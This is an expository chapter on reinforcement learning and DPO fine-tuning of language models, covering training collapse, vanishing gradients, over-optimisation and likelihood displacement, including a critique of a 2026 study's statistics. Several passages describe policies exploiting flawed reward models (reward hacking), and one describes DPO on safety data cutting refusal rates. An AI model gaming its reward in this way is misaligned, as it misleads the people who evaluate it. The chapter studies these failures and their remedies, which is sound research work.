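Developers often combine offline and online training. Offline training, such as DPO, uses a fixed set of labelled answers, while online training scores new answers as the policy generates them. A cautious developer might choose a large β for the offline stage to keep the policy close to the reference model. The policy then begins online training with answers similar to the reference model's, which the reward model should score more accurately.

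Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report that this caution backfires. They trained Qwen3-14B using DPO with β set to 0.31, 1.00 or 2.38. They then tuned each version online on school mathematics problems, using the mean score of three reward models, each with 1.7 billion parameters, as the reward. The reward models had been trained on general chat preferences, while the true reward was the share of correct final answers.

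The researchers divided each reward by its starting value and defined the Goodhart gap as the proxy result minus the true result. They measured damage by summing the gap over training, counting only the periods when it was positive. The damage rose from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8 as β increased. According to their explanation, a large β narrows the policy's range of answers, which makes the reward models disagree more about those answers, and online training then exploits the disagreement.

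The evidence for this effect is weak. Sahoo and colleagues report one run per setting with no error bars, but they describe the increasing order as statistically significant. Three results can fall in six orders, so chance would produce an increasing order a sixth of the time. They also fit a three-parameter curve to the three points and use it to recommend a β of about 1.08, although they acknowledge that such a fit is exact by construction.

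The damage score has a more serious problem. The gap was negative for most of training, which by definition means that true performance held up better than the proxy reward, relative to their starting values. At the smallest β, the gap reached about −3 million. The most likely cause is that the first evaluation had no correct answers, because the formula would then divide every later accuracy by a number close to zero. The damage score ignores negative gaps, so it would stay near zero for a run that started this way, whatever the policy did.

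The measurements do not support the proposed explanation either. Entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's choices are, was between 0.81 and 0.82 after offline training at every β. It then rose slightly during online training at the largest β, where the explanation predicts a collapse. The proof is meant to show that entropy falls as β grows, but it derives a rise. Disagreement among the reward models did increase with β, from 1.80 to 2.09, but the answers moved closer to the reward models' training data. The strength of the online KL penalty also depended on β, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the offline stage.

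The study covered one model family and one task, so even cleaner measurements could not have established a general rule. It leaves open whether conservative offline training reduces or worsens later reward hacking.

A simpler reason not to rely on conservative training is that it leaves every error in the online reward model in place, so its protection, much like that of a KL penalty, lasts only while online optimisation stays weak. Suppose conservative training makes a flawed answer ten times rarer, and the online reward model scores that answer 0.5 points above an equally good one. By the formula for the optimal policy, online training with any KL coefficient below about 0.22 more than undoes the reduction. Conservative training also gives up some of the improvement available from the offline data.

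## Why reinforcement learning runs become unstable and collapse

Ensembles, retraining and audits are all meant to correct the reward. A reinforcement learning run can also fail because of how it updates the policy, even when the reward is right. Developers call both kinds of failure collapse, but they need different remedies. A better reward model does not stop updates from overshooting. If the reward is faulty, steadier updates will still optimise the policy for it.

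### A run that looked healthy

Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) documented an early public example of collapse in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, a report from Fudan University and ByteDance. They tuned a Chinese chat model with 7 billion parameters using ordinary PPO. The training loss settled smoothly and the average reward kept climbing, but people and GPT-4 did not find the higher-scoring answers better. The policy had fallen into fixed patterns that the reward model overrated, a failure the researchers called "pattern collapse".

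Four other measurements changed as the reward and the evaluations drifted apart:

- The KL divergence from the reference model rose.
- Perplexity fell. This is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, and a low value means that the policy finds its own text very predictable.
- The answers became longer.
- The distribution of rewards on a fixed set of prompts kept its shape while training was stable, then grew a long tail of unusually high scores.

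Based on the last measurement, the researchers argue that the policy is probably at its best before the collapse, because the maximum reward a good answer can earn varies by prompt. A policy that keeps raising its scores past those limits is likely exploiting the reward model.

This was over-optimisation by the definitions used so far. The optimiser raised the reward it was given, so the loss curve showed no sign of a problem. Zheng and colleagues still looked for a fix in PPO itself, because its settings determine how fast and how far the policy moves.

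### How PPO updates the policy

PPO treats every token as a separate action. The state s is the prompt plus the text so far, and π(a|s) is the policy's probability of writing token a next. In each round, PPO takes a new batch of the policy's scored answers and must estimate how much each token contributed to a score given only after the full answer.

For this it uses a value model, also called a critic, which estimates from an unfinished answer how much reward is still to come. Let Vₜ be the estimate just before token t and rₜ the reward received at that token, which is zero until the last one if there is no KL penalty. The error in the estimate at each token is

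δₜ = rₜ + Vₜ₊₁ − Vₜ

The advantage, which measures how much better the token turned out than expected, combines this error with later ones:

Aₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

This version of the formula omits the general version's discount on later rewards. Suppose a three-token answer earns a reward of 1, and the value estimates before its tokens are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. The errors are then 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1. With λ = 0, these are also the advantages. With λ = 1, the advantages are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, because each token's advantage is the sum of its own error and all later errors. Zheng and colleagues used λ = 0.9.

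A poor value model can cause training to update the policy in the wrong direction. If the third estimate were 1.5 instead of 0.9, the last token of this good answer would have an advantage of −0.5, and training would make it less likely. A higher λ makes the earlier tokens' advantages depend less on such errors, but adds noise from the text that follows them. The problem is worst at the start of training, because developers usually copy the value model from the reward model, which has learned to score only finished answers.

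PPO usually takes several gradient steps on the same batch, so the policy soon differs from the one that wrote the answers. The probability ratio ρ = π(a|s)/π_old(a|s) measures the difference for each token, and PPO maximises the average of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest endpoint. With ε = 0.2, a token with an original probability of 10% gets no further incentive to increase once it passes 12% if its advantage is positive, or to decrease once it falls below 8% if its advantage is negative.

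Clipping does not prevent every large update. On the first step after sampling, every ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect. If other updates have tripled the probability of a token whose advantage is −1, the formula takes the smaller of −3 and −1.2, which is the unclipped −3, so the gradient grows with the ratio. Clipping also limits change relative to the latest policy, not the reference model, so permitted changes accumulate. A token whose probability starts at 1% and is multiplied by 1.2 each round reaches 95% after 25 rounds.

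At the end of each round, PPO trains the value model to reduce the squared difference between its estimates and the rewards that followed. If the policy changes quickly, those estimates become out of date, making the next round's advantages less reliable.

### What made PPO more stable

Zheng and colleagues tested the common modifications to PPO and combined the most useful in a variant they named PPO-max.

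| Change | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| KL penalty on every token | Long-lasting stability; the most important change |
| Normalising and clipping rewards | Steadier, but the warning signs still drifted upwards |
| Training the value model before the policy | Steadier, with better advantage estimates |
| Rescaling rewards by their running spread | No benefit |
| Different limits on the probability ratio | Little effect |
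| Clipping the size of the gradient | No clear difference |
| Bonus for varied output (entropy bonus) | Could work, but a 10% change in one threshold made training fail |

PPO-max uses the first three changes. It also clips gradients, limits the value model's loss, reuses only a small store of past answers and mixes in some pretraining text. Its training stayed stable for 10,000 steps. Applying PPO directly to the pretrained model, without supervised fine-tuning, severely damaged the model's language.

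The importance of the KL penalty is compatible with the finding by Gao and colleagues that it works much like early stopping, because a penalty that keeps the policy's divergence low lets training continue for more steps before the reward model becomes unreliable. Zheng and colleagues measured how stable training was over those steps. They also compared the finished PPO-max models with supervised models and with ChatGPT. In English, annotators preferred PPO-max to the supervised model by 62% to 5% on harmlessness and by 44% to 30% on helpfulness. They did not compare PPO-max with an ordinary PPO run stopped before its collapse, which might have done as well.

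### When all the answers score alike

A run can also stall because the gradient almost disappears. For one prompt, the gradient of the average reward is

∇V = E[ (r(y) − V) · ∇log π(y) ]

where V is now the average reward of the policy's answers to that prompt. If every likely answer earns about the same reward, the first factor is close to zero. The softmax function, which turns the network's outputs into probabilities, keeps the second factor from growing large enough to compensate. The same thing happens whether the answers are all good or all bad.

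Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that

‖∇V‖ ≤ 6 · L · G · s^(2/3)

Here L is the answer's length, s is the standard deviation of the reward across the policy's answers, and G measures how strongly the network's outputs respond to its parameters. Reducing s by a factor of 1,000 lowers the limit by a factor of 100. The result also applies to PPO at the start of each round.

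In a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, three had many prompts for which a pretrained model's answers all had similarly low scores. Reinforcement learning barely improved the model's answers to those prompts. To test whether the gradient was the cause, rather than a failure to sample good answers, the researchers built small classification tasks in which they could compute the gradient exactly. Reinforcement learning still made little progress on the affected examples, while supervised training solved them quickly.

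Raising the learning rate did not help, because it enlarges the updates from all prompts, so the affected prompts still contribute a negligible share. The widely used optimiser Adam has the same limitation, since it rescales the gradient of the whole batch. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, the default run reached a training reward of 0.10, and raising the learning rate, the sampling temperature or an entropy bonus did not improve it. Supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning raised the reward to 0.54. Fine-tuning with only 1% of the labelled prompts and 40% of the training steps kept 96% of the benefit. This gives one reason why Zheng and colleagues needed supervised fine-tuning.

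Those experiments used small models and no rewards learned from human feedback. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory to learned rewards and tested it on models of up to 8 billion parameters. The paper proved that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to v^(−1/3), where v is the variance of the reward across the initial policy's answers. Cutting the variance a thousandfold therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer.

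Benchmarks for reward models usually measure accuracy, the share of answer pairs that the model ranks correctly, regardless of how far apart the scores are. A reward model that scores three answers 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 in the right order is perfectly accurate but gives the policy little to learn from. In some of the experiments, training on a less accurate proxy with more widely spread scores worked better than training on the true reward. The spread also depends on the policy, so a reward model that works well for training one language model may train another very slowly.

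### When one token dominates the gradient

The KL penalty can cause the opposite problem. Melo, Abate and Gal (2025), in *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning*, point to its gradient:

∇KL = E[ ∇log π(a|s) · ( log(π(a|s)/π₀(a|s)) + 1 ) ]

The factor in brackets has no upper limit. If the policy writes a token to which the reference model gave almost no probability, that single token can contribute a very large gradient. For a token that the policy writes 10% of the time, the factor is:

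| Reference model's probability | Factor |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0 |
| 0.1% | 5.6 |
| One in a billion | 19.4 |
| 10⁻³⁰ | 67.8 |

The growth is logarithmic, so only extremely unlikely tokens produce extreme values. Their effect depends on β, the weight of the penalty. At β = 0.05, the one-in-a-billion token adds a KL contribution of 0.97, which is about the same size as the advantages, since these are often rescaled to be around 1. At β = 1, it adds 19.4, which outweighs the reward signal.

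Developers commonly clip large gradients. If the gradient g is longer than a limit c, they replace it with c · g/‖g‖, which shortens it without changing its direction. Suppose the reward contributes (1, 0) to a two-parameter gradient and the unlikely token contributes (0, 19.4). Their sum is (1, 19.4), and clipping it to length 1 gives about (0.05, 1.00). The step is now small, but nearly all of it still comes from one token, and the reward's contribution has shrunk by 95%.

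### Collapse with a correct reward

Melo and colleagues studied how fast they could train before a run broke down. They used a verifiable reward, which gave credit for correct mathematical answers. There was no flawed reward model to exploit, so the results show a failure of the updates, though runs may fail at different settings with a learned preference reward.

They tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular alternative to PPO that needs no value model. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of answers, here eight, and calculates one advantage for each whole answer:

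A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training was stable at the standard settings. With a learning rate five times higher and a batch twelve times smaller, the model learned faster at first, but its accuracy soon dropped well below that of the untuned model and did not recover. Two related algorithms, Dr.GRPO and REINFORCE, collapsed in the same way. Each experiment used five random seeds.

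Standard ratio clipping with ε = 0.2 did not prevent the collapse, even when the researchers reused each batch so that clipping could take effect. Tighter limits helped but lowered accuracy. A KL penalty reduced the instability only at a high strength (β = 1), and it also lowered accuracy. The largest gradients, measured before clipping, grew when the penalty was added. The penalty's unbounded gradient is a weakness in it as a remedy, but it cannot have caused the original collapses because those runs had no KL penalty.

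Curvature-aware policy optimisation (CAPO) prevented the collapse by estimating how far each token's update would shift the policy and leaving out tokens whose predicted effect was too large. It discarded fewer than 8% of tokens. It needed a thirtieth of the standard run's sampled answers to match that run's accuracy on the training dataset, and a ninth to match it on a set of eight other benchmarks.

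Melo and colleagues also prove that CAPO improves the policy at every step, but the proof does not cover the version they ran. The proof assumes that every accepted update has a predicted gain above a positive threshold. For simplicity, the implementation accepted any predicted change close enough to zero, including small losses. The support for CAPO as implemented therefore comes from the experiments, which used one model and 100 training steps.

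### Group-based training with a search engine

GRPO can collapse at ordinary settings when the model also uses tools. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to answer factual questions using a search engine. This reward was verifiable too, since an answer had to match the known one exactly. All four models, two pretrained and two instruction-tuned, collapsed within 300 steps.

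In one run, the reward at first rose while the probability of correct answers stayed flat. From about step 60 to step 120, the reward kept rising while correct answers became less probable. After step 120, their probability fell sharply, the gradients exploded, and the model began to output random tokens.

Training can make correct answers less likely, which Deng and colleagues trace to what correct and incorrect answers share. Suppose two answers in a group of eight are right, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight begin with the same sensible search query, the two positive and six negative updates to that query cancel exactly. By step 140, the first search in about 60% of wrong answers retrieved the same documents as the search in a correct one.

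Differences in confidence can then make wrong answers outweigh right ones in the update. The gradient on a token's own logit is proportional to 1 − π(a|s), so a wrong token with a probability of 1% produces a gradient about ten times as large as one with a probability of 90%. Because right and wrong answers have similar internal representations, lowering the probability of a wrong answer also lowers the probability of right ones. These lower probabilities then produce larger gradients in the next update. Text from the search engine worsens the problem because it differs from the model's own writing and makes the model less sure of what follows.

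The researchers tested this explanation by adding a penalty that applies only when the probability of a step in a good or neutral answer falls. A weight of 0.01 delayed the collapse from about step 200 to step 220, while a weight of 0.2 prevented it. With the larger weight, the pretrained 7-billion-parameter model averaged 48.0% over seven benchmarks, compared with 35.0% for the best GRPO checkpoint from before a collapse. This is good evidence that stopping the fall in probability prevents the collapse, but weaker evidence for the full mechanism, because the penalty also keeps the policy closer to its previous version, which could stabilise training for other reasons.

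Earlier projects had found PPO more stable on such tasks. Published PPO results for the same 7-billion-parameter model averaged 43.1%. PPO's value model can give a good search query a positive advantage even when the final answer is wrong, whereas GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. This could plausibly explain the difference, but Deng and colleagues did not test it separately.

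Ordinary preference tuning has no search results in the middle of an answer, so it lacks one of the causes that Deng and colleagues identify. But with a learned reward, GRPO can amplify differences that are only noise in the reward model. Exact-match rewards often tie, and a group in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong produces no update. Learned scores seldom tie, which avoids this vanishing gradient, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation even when the scores are very close. Two scores of 0.50 and 0.51 therefore become advantages of −1 and +1, the same as scores of 0 and 1.

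### Warning signs

In the runs with verifiable rewards, the collapse eventually showed up in the reward, because an answer checker gives no credit for nonsense. In the run by Zheng and colleagues, the learned reward kept rising during the collapse. Other warning signs can also differ between runs. Their policy became more predictable and wrote longer answers as it collapsed, while the search models became less predictable with almost no change in length. Developers therefore need to read several measurements together and compare samples of the text.

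| Warning sign | What it measures | What else can cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid rise in KL divergence | Distance from the reference model | Useful learning; harmless changes of style |
| Falling perplexity | More predictable text | Learning a required format |
| Sharp rise in entropy | Less certainty about the next token | An entropy bonus; unfamiliar prompts or tool results |
| Longer answers | Amount of text | Useful detail; a length bias in an otherwise stable run |
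| Long tail of high rewards | A few answers with exceptional scores | Real improvement on some prompts |
| Almost equal rewards for one prompt | Little signal to learn from | A prompt the policy has already mastered |
| Spikes in gradient size | Updates dominated by a few samples | An unusual batch; a very unlikely token in the KL term |
| Falling probability of good answers | Loss of confidence in what the reward favours | Probability moving to other good answers |

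## Direct preference optimisation and falling likelihoods

In the search-engine runs that Deng and colleagues studied, correct answers became less likely while the reward was still rising. DPO uses no reinforcement learning, but it can also make the answers that labelers chose less likely, and it can over-optimise.

### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, looked for over-optimisation in DPO and two related methods. All three train on a fixed set of labelled pairs, and their losses depend on the preference margin:

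m = log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))

| Method | Loss for one pair |
|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(βm) |
| Identity preference optimisation (IPO) | (βm − 1)² |
| Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) | max(0, 1 − βm) |

The researchers trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. They used seven values of β for each method, which gave seven KL budgets. GPT-4 then compared each model's summaries with those in the dataset on 256 held-out prompts.

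With all three methods, the win rate first rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Runs with wide KL budgets performed best after training on about a quarter of the data and then deteriorated. This decline began during the first pass through the pairs, so repeated training on the same examples cannot explain it. The smallest model reached much higher divergences and began to over-optimise almost immediately. IPO kept the divergence lower than the other two methods, and the largest IPO model showed little or no over-optimisation.

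Rafailov and colleagues fitted the reinforcement learning law of Gao and colleagues to these results, with the win rate in place of the gold reward. The law's typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. However, a quadratic in d, the square root of the divergence, fitted about as well as the law. The older law for best-of-n has this quadratic form, so the data support a rise and then a fall in win rate but don't favour either law. A win rate from 256 prompts also has a standard error of about three points.

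Two training statistics, the loss and the share of pairs that the implied reward ranked correctly, had little relation to the win rate. There was a weak relation for IPO, but only because larger models did better on both measures. A developer who selects the checkpoint with the lowest loss could therefore easily select an over-optimised one.

Park and colleagues' length penalty did not solve the problem either. In a test on the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the penalty changed the win rate at a given KL divergence, but the win rate still declined, and the penalty may have made the decline worse. Length is therefore not the only feature that DPO exploits. Length explained more of the implied reward in smaller models and under tighter KL budgets, so the researchers suggested that a policy with limited capacity relies more on simple features.

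They attribute the decline to answers that nobody compared. A preference dataset covers a tiny fraction of the possible answers, and the loss does not directly constrain the rest. Suppose a model gives answers A, B and C equal probability, one labeler prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody judges C. The DPO loss is then lowest whenever A and B are equally likely. Probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2% achieve this, but so do 1%, 1% and 98%. The derivation of DPO guarantees a single best policy only if the data cover every answer.

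To see where the probability goes, Rafailov and colleagues trained a small recurrent network to choose paths through a tree, using a single preference between two paths. All three methods moved substantial probability to paths outside the training data, though the amount varied considerably between runs.

### The gradient of the DPO loss

The slope of −log σ(z) is −σ(−z). The reference model is fixed, so its terms disappear from the gradient of m, which leaves

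∇loss = −βσ(−βm) · ( ∇log π(y⁺) − ∇log π(y⁻) )

A training step follows the negative of this gradient, which pushes the log-probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected one down, with the same weight βσ(−βm) on both. With β = 0.1, the weight is 0.05 at the start of training, when the margin is zero, and about 0.012 at a margin of 20 nats. The weight never reaches zero, so DPO keeps pushing the two answers apart however well it already separates them.

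The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-probabilities, measured relative to the reference model, so both can fall while the loss improves. Suppose training lowers the chosen answer's log-probability by 10 nats and the rejected answer's by 30. The difference rises from 0 to 20 nats and, with β = 0.1, the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.13, but the chosen answer is about 22,000 times less likely than before.

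The loss is also more sensitive to the rejected answer's probability once that answer is the less likely one. Write p⁺ and p⁻ for the two probabilities. Differentiating the loss gives

∂loss/∂p⁺ = −βσ(−βm)/p⁺

∂loss/∂p⁻ = βσ(−βm)/p⁻

The second slope is p⁺/p⁻ times as steep as the first. Suppose both answers start with a probability of 1%, and training lowers the chosen one to 0.5% and the rejected one to 0.001%, so the ratio is 500. Lowering the rejected answer by another 0.0009 percentage points, to 0.0001%, would widen the margin as much as raising the chosen answer from 0.5% to 5%.

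This imbalance alone does not make the chosen answer less likely, because training changes the network's parameters rather than changing the probabilities directly. If the network could set each answer's logit separately, a DPO step would raise the chosen answer's logit by a small amount δ and lower the rejected answer's by δ. The chosen answer's log-probability would then change by about δ(1 − p⁺ + p⁻), which is never negative. The chosen answer's probability can fall because the two answers share parameters, so an update that lowers the rejected answer's logit can also lower the chosen answer's.

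### Gradient entanglement

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, worked out when this happens. Let g⁺ and g⁻ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities. For a small step, the changes are approximately

Δlog π(y⁺) = C · ( ‖g⁺‖² − ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ )

Δlog π(y⁻) = C · ( ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ − ‖g⁻‖² )

where C is the learning rate multiplied by βσ(−βm). The inner product ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ measures how much a change that favours one answer also favours the other. Yuan and colleagues call this coupling gradient entanglement. The following invented values show the three possible outcomes:

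| ‖g⁺‖² | ‖g⁻‖² | ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ | Change in chosen answer | Change in rejected answer | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 2 | +2C | −7C | +9C |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | −C | −4C | +3C |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | +4C | +C | +3C |

The margin widens in every row, as the loss requires, but only the first row has the outcome a developer would want. In the last row, the rejected answer becomes more likely, which could matter if it is unsafe. Yuan and colleagues found both joint rises and joint falls on the Reddit summaries. The rejected answer often had the larger gradient, which favours a joint fall. They also proved in simplified settings that the inner product grows as the two answers share more tokens.

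### Where the lost probability goes

If the chosen and rejected answers both become less likely, other answers must become more likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for the fall in the chosen answer's probability. They consider it benign if the answers that become more likely are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if those answers are much worse.

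They began with the simplest case, in which each prompt contained a statement and the model had to answer with a single token to say whether it agreed. After supervised fine-tuning on the preferred tokens, they applied DPO to one randomly selected prompt, such as one that taught the model to prefer "No" to "Never". The table gives the largest fall during training, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Preference | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
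|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | A variant of "no"; several variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Variants of "no"; "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Variants of "sure"; "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

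The largest fall in the preferred token's probability was one of the least harmful, because when Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability moved to tokens such as "yes" in lower case or with a space in front. In the damaging cases, the preferred and rejected tokens had similar meanings, and tokens with the opposite meaning gained probability. Displacement also occurred without the supervised stage and with IPO in place of DPO. Earlier work attributed it to limited model capacity, multiple training examples or long answers, but none of these is necessary, since it occurred with one prompt and one-token answers.

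Razin and colleagues trace the effect to how a language model calculates probabilities. The network turns the text so far into a vector h, the hidden embedding. Each token z in the vocabulary has its own vector W_z, its unembedding, and the token's logit is the inner product of h and W_z. A DPO step moves h in the direction W⁺ − W⁻, the difference between the preferred and rejected tokens' unembeddings. A third token's logit rises most if its unembedding points in that direction.

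Suppose the unembeddings have two coordinates, of which the first measures agreement:

| Token | Unembedding | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | (2, 0) | +2 | 5% | 75% |
| No | (−2, 1) | −2 | 85% | 24% |
| Never | (−3, 1) | −3 | 10% | 1% |

Subtracting the unembedding of "Never" from that of "No" gives (1, 0), which points towards agreement because "No" is less negative than "Never". Adding this difference to h lowers the logit of "No" by 2 and that of "Never" by 3, so the preference margin grows by 1. "Yes" gains most of the probability even though it is not in the training pair. The example leaves out the simultaneous update to the unembeddings, which helps the preferred token.

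### The CHES score

For longer answers, the hidden embeddings at each position also matter. Razin and colleagues use them to define the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let H⁺ be the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts the chosen answer's tokens, and H⁻ the same sum for the rejected answer. Then

CHES = ⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ − ‖H⁺‖²

The score is high when the model represents the two answers similarly, relative to the size of the chosen answer's representation. It has the same form as the condition that Yuan and colleagues derived for the chosen answer's likelihood to fall, but uses sums of hidden embeddings instead of gradients. Calculating it takes only one forward pass through the data. The score is simplified by setting some coefficients to one, which the researchers justify by finding that they were mostly positive in practice.

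They tested the score on two preference datasets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm. For each model, they selected groups of 512 pairs at five points between the lowest and highest scores and trained on each group separately. On UltraFeedback, the ranking by CHES exactly matched the ranking by severity of displacement. The chosen answers became much less likely in the high-scoring groups and more likely in the low-scoring ones. Neither edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one answer into the other, nor the similarity of the two answers' final hidden embeddings predicted displacement.

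A longer rejected answer also tends to raise the CHES score, because hidden embeddings from current models nearly always have positive inner products with one another. The researchers therefore use a length-normalised version when they filter data.

### A safety dataset that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues then tested whether displacement could undermine safety training. They used two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests. A judge model identified the refusals, and the researchers marked these as preferable to answers that complied. If both answers refused or both complied, a reward model picked the better one.

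DPO on these pairs made the models less safe. On the training prompts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. Helpfulness cannot explain the change, because the dataset contained only unsafe requests and the labels favoured refusing them.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. Training the model to prefer one refusal to another resembles training it to prefer "No" to "Never", and probability moved from refusals to compliance. Training only on pairs in which both answers complied did similar damage.

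Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores prevented the fall and raised the refusal rate. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but keeping more brought the problem back. The discarded pairs mostly contained two answers of the same type. The judge model had already labelled the types, so using those labels to remove same-type pairs might achieve much of the same benefit. CHES should be more useful for ordinary preference data, where the answers are harder to sort into two types.

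### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, give another account of where the probability goes. They study the part of the update that pushes the rejected answer down, which lowers that answer's logit and raises every other answer's logit in proportion to its current probability. If the rejected answer is already very unlikely, the most likely answer gains so much that the rest lose probability to it. They call this the squeezing effect.

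The following calculation applies one such step, of size 1, to four answers whose logits the model can set separately:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70% | 20% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| After pushing D down | 80% | 14% | 6.2% | 0.02% |
| After pushing A down instead | 59% | 28% | 12.5% | 0.1% |

Pushing D down lowered the probabilities of B and C by about a third each, even though D had almost no probability to begin with. If B is the chosen answer, the step has made it less likely. Pushing down the most likely answer instead spreads its probability over the others.

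In Ren and Sutherland's experiments, DPO lowered the probability of even unrelated answers much faster than supervised fine-tuning did. The lost probability moved to the answer the model produces by taking the most likely token at each step. Longer training strengthened the effect. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) finds the same pattern in models that process images as well as text. It attributes this to "easy negatives", rejected answers that already have low probability under the model but still contribute a large gradient.

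Squeezing explains why old or borrowed preference data can be risky, since the policy may give the rejected answers very little probability. The similarity of the answers better explains the results of the single-token tests and the refusal experiment. In the single-token tests, the preferred token was usually the most likely one, so squeezing should have raised its probability, but the probability collapsed. In the refusal experiment, the models had written both answers themselves, so the rejected answers were not especially unlikely.

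The two accounts are compatible because they describe different parts of the process. Entanglement determines whether a small training step lowers the likelihood of the chosen answer. Squeezing and the geometry of the embeddings help to predict which answers become more likely, and either can have the larger effect, depending on the data.

### Is the fall always harmful?

The probability of the chosen answers can fall while the model improves. Rafailov and colleagues plotted the win rate against the size of this fall on held-out data. The win rate rose at first and declined only when the fall became large.

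Some decline in the likelihood of chosen answers is to be expected. Developers often fine-tune the reference model π₀ on the chosen answers before using DPO, so those answers resemble its own output. The average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over that output is −KL(π₀‖π), which is negative whenever the policy π differs from π₀. Any change to the policy, good or bad, therefore lowers the average log-likelihood of the reference model's answers.

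Razin and colleagues point out that DPO often improves general instruction-following, so likelihood displacement must often be benign. It matters more when few answers are acceptable, as when a model should refuse a request or solve a mathematical problem.

### What the remedies constrain

Researchers have proposed several ways to limit the fall:

| Remedy | What it constrains | What it leaves open |
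|---|---|---|
| Supervised term | The chosen answer's own probability, on every pair | How good the chosen answer is |
| DPO-Positive | Falls in the chosen answer below its reference probability | Where other probability goes |
| IPO | The size of the preference margin | Whether both answers fall |
| Filtering by CHES | Which pairs enter the training data | What happens on the remaining pairs |

A supervised term subtracts λ log π(y⁺) from the loss, which adds a steady push towards the chosen answer. In the second row of the entanglement example, the chosen answer becomes less likely because 4 − 5 is negative. At the start of training with β = 0.1, any λ above 0.0125 would reverse that fall. In the experiment by Razin and colleagues, the term prevented the drop in refusals, but CHES filtering raised the refusal rate more. The supervised term also pushes the policy to imitate every chosen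 answer, including those that were only the better of two poor answers.

As Yuan and colleagues describe it, DPO-Positive adds a penalty to the DPO loss only when the chosen answer is less likely than under the reference model. A modest fall in likelihood can accompany real improvement, so a strong penalty might give up some of the benefit of tuning.

IPO addresses a different weakness. When labelers always prefer one answer to another, the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows, whatever the value of β. The IPO loss is lowest at a finite margin, which is 10 nats at β = 0.1 in the version above. This gives β firmer control over the distance from the reference model and is consistent with the lower divergences that Rafailov and colleagues measured. IPO therefore limits over-optimisation, but it does not prevent displacement, because a policy can reach a margin of 10 nats by lowering the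 log-probability of the chosen answer by 5 nats and that of the rejected answer by 15.

Yuan and colleagues propose changing the update, either by normalising the two gradients or by applying the loss only to selected tokens. Normalising could help because, under their equations, the inner product of two gradients of the same length cannot exceed ‖g⁺‖², so a small step cannot lower the likelihood of the chosen answer or raise that of the rejected one.

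### Comparing the variants

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared plain DPO with 19 variants. Li used each method to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on pairs of the model's own solutions to school mathematics problems, with five random seeds per method. None of the variants was significantly better than plain DPO after a Bonferroni correction, which lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.0026 to account for the 19 comparisons.

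| Method | Mean accuracy | Difference from DPO (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO (adds preferences to supervised training) | 53.9% | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPO-Positive | 53.6% | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.4% | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| DPO | 49.8% | – | – |
| SimPO (no reference model) | 38.2% | −11.5 | < 0.0001 |

Li concludes that developers can safely use plain DPO, but the experiment was too small to show that the variants are equivalent. Li states that five seeds gave an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one point, yet ORPO's lead of four points was not statistically significant. Without the correction, the differences for both ORPO and DPO-Positive would have been significant.

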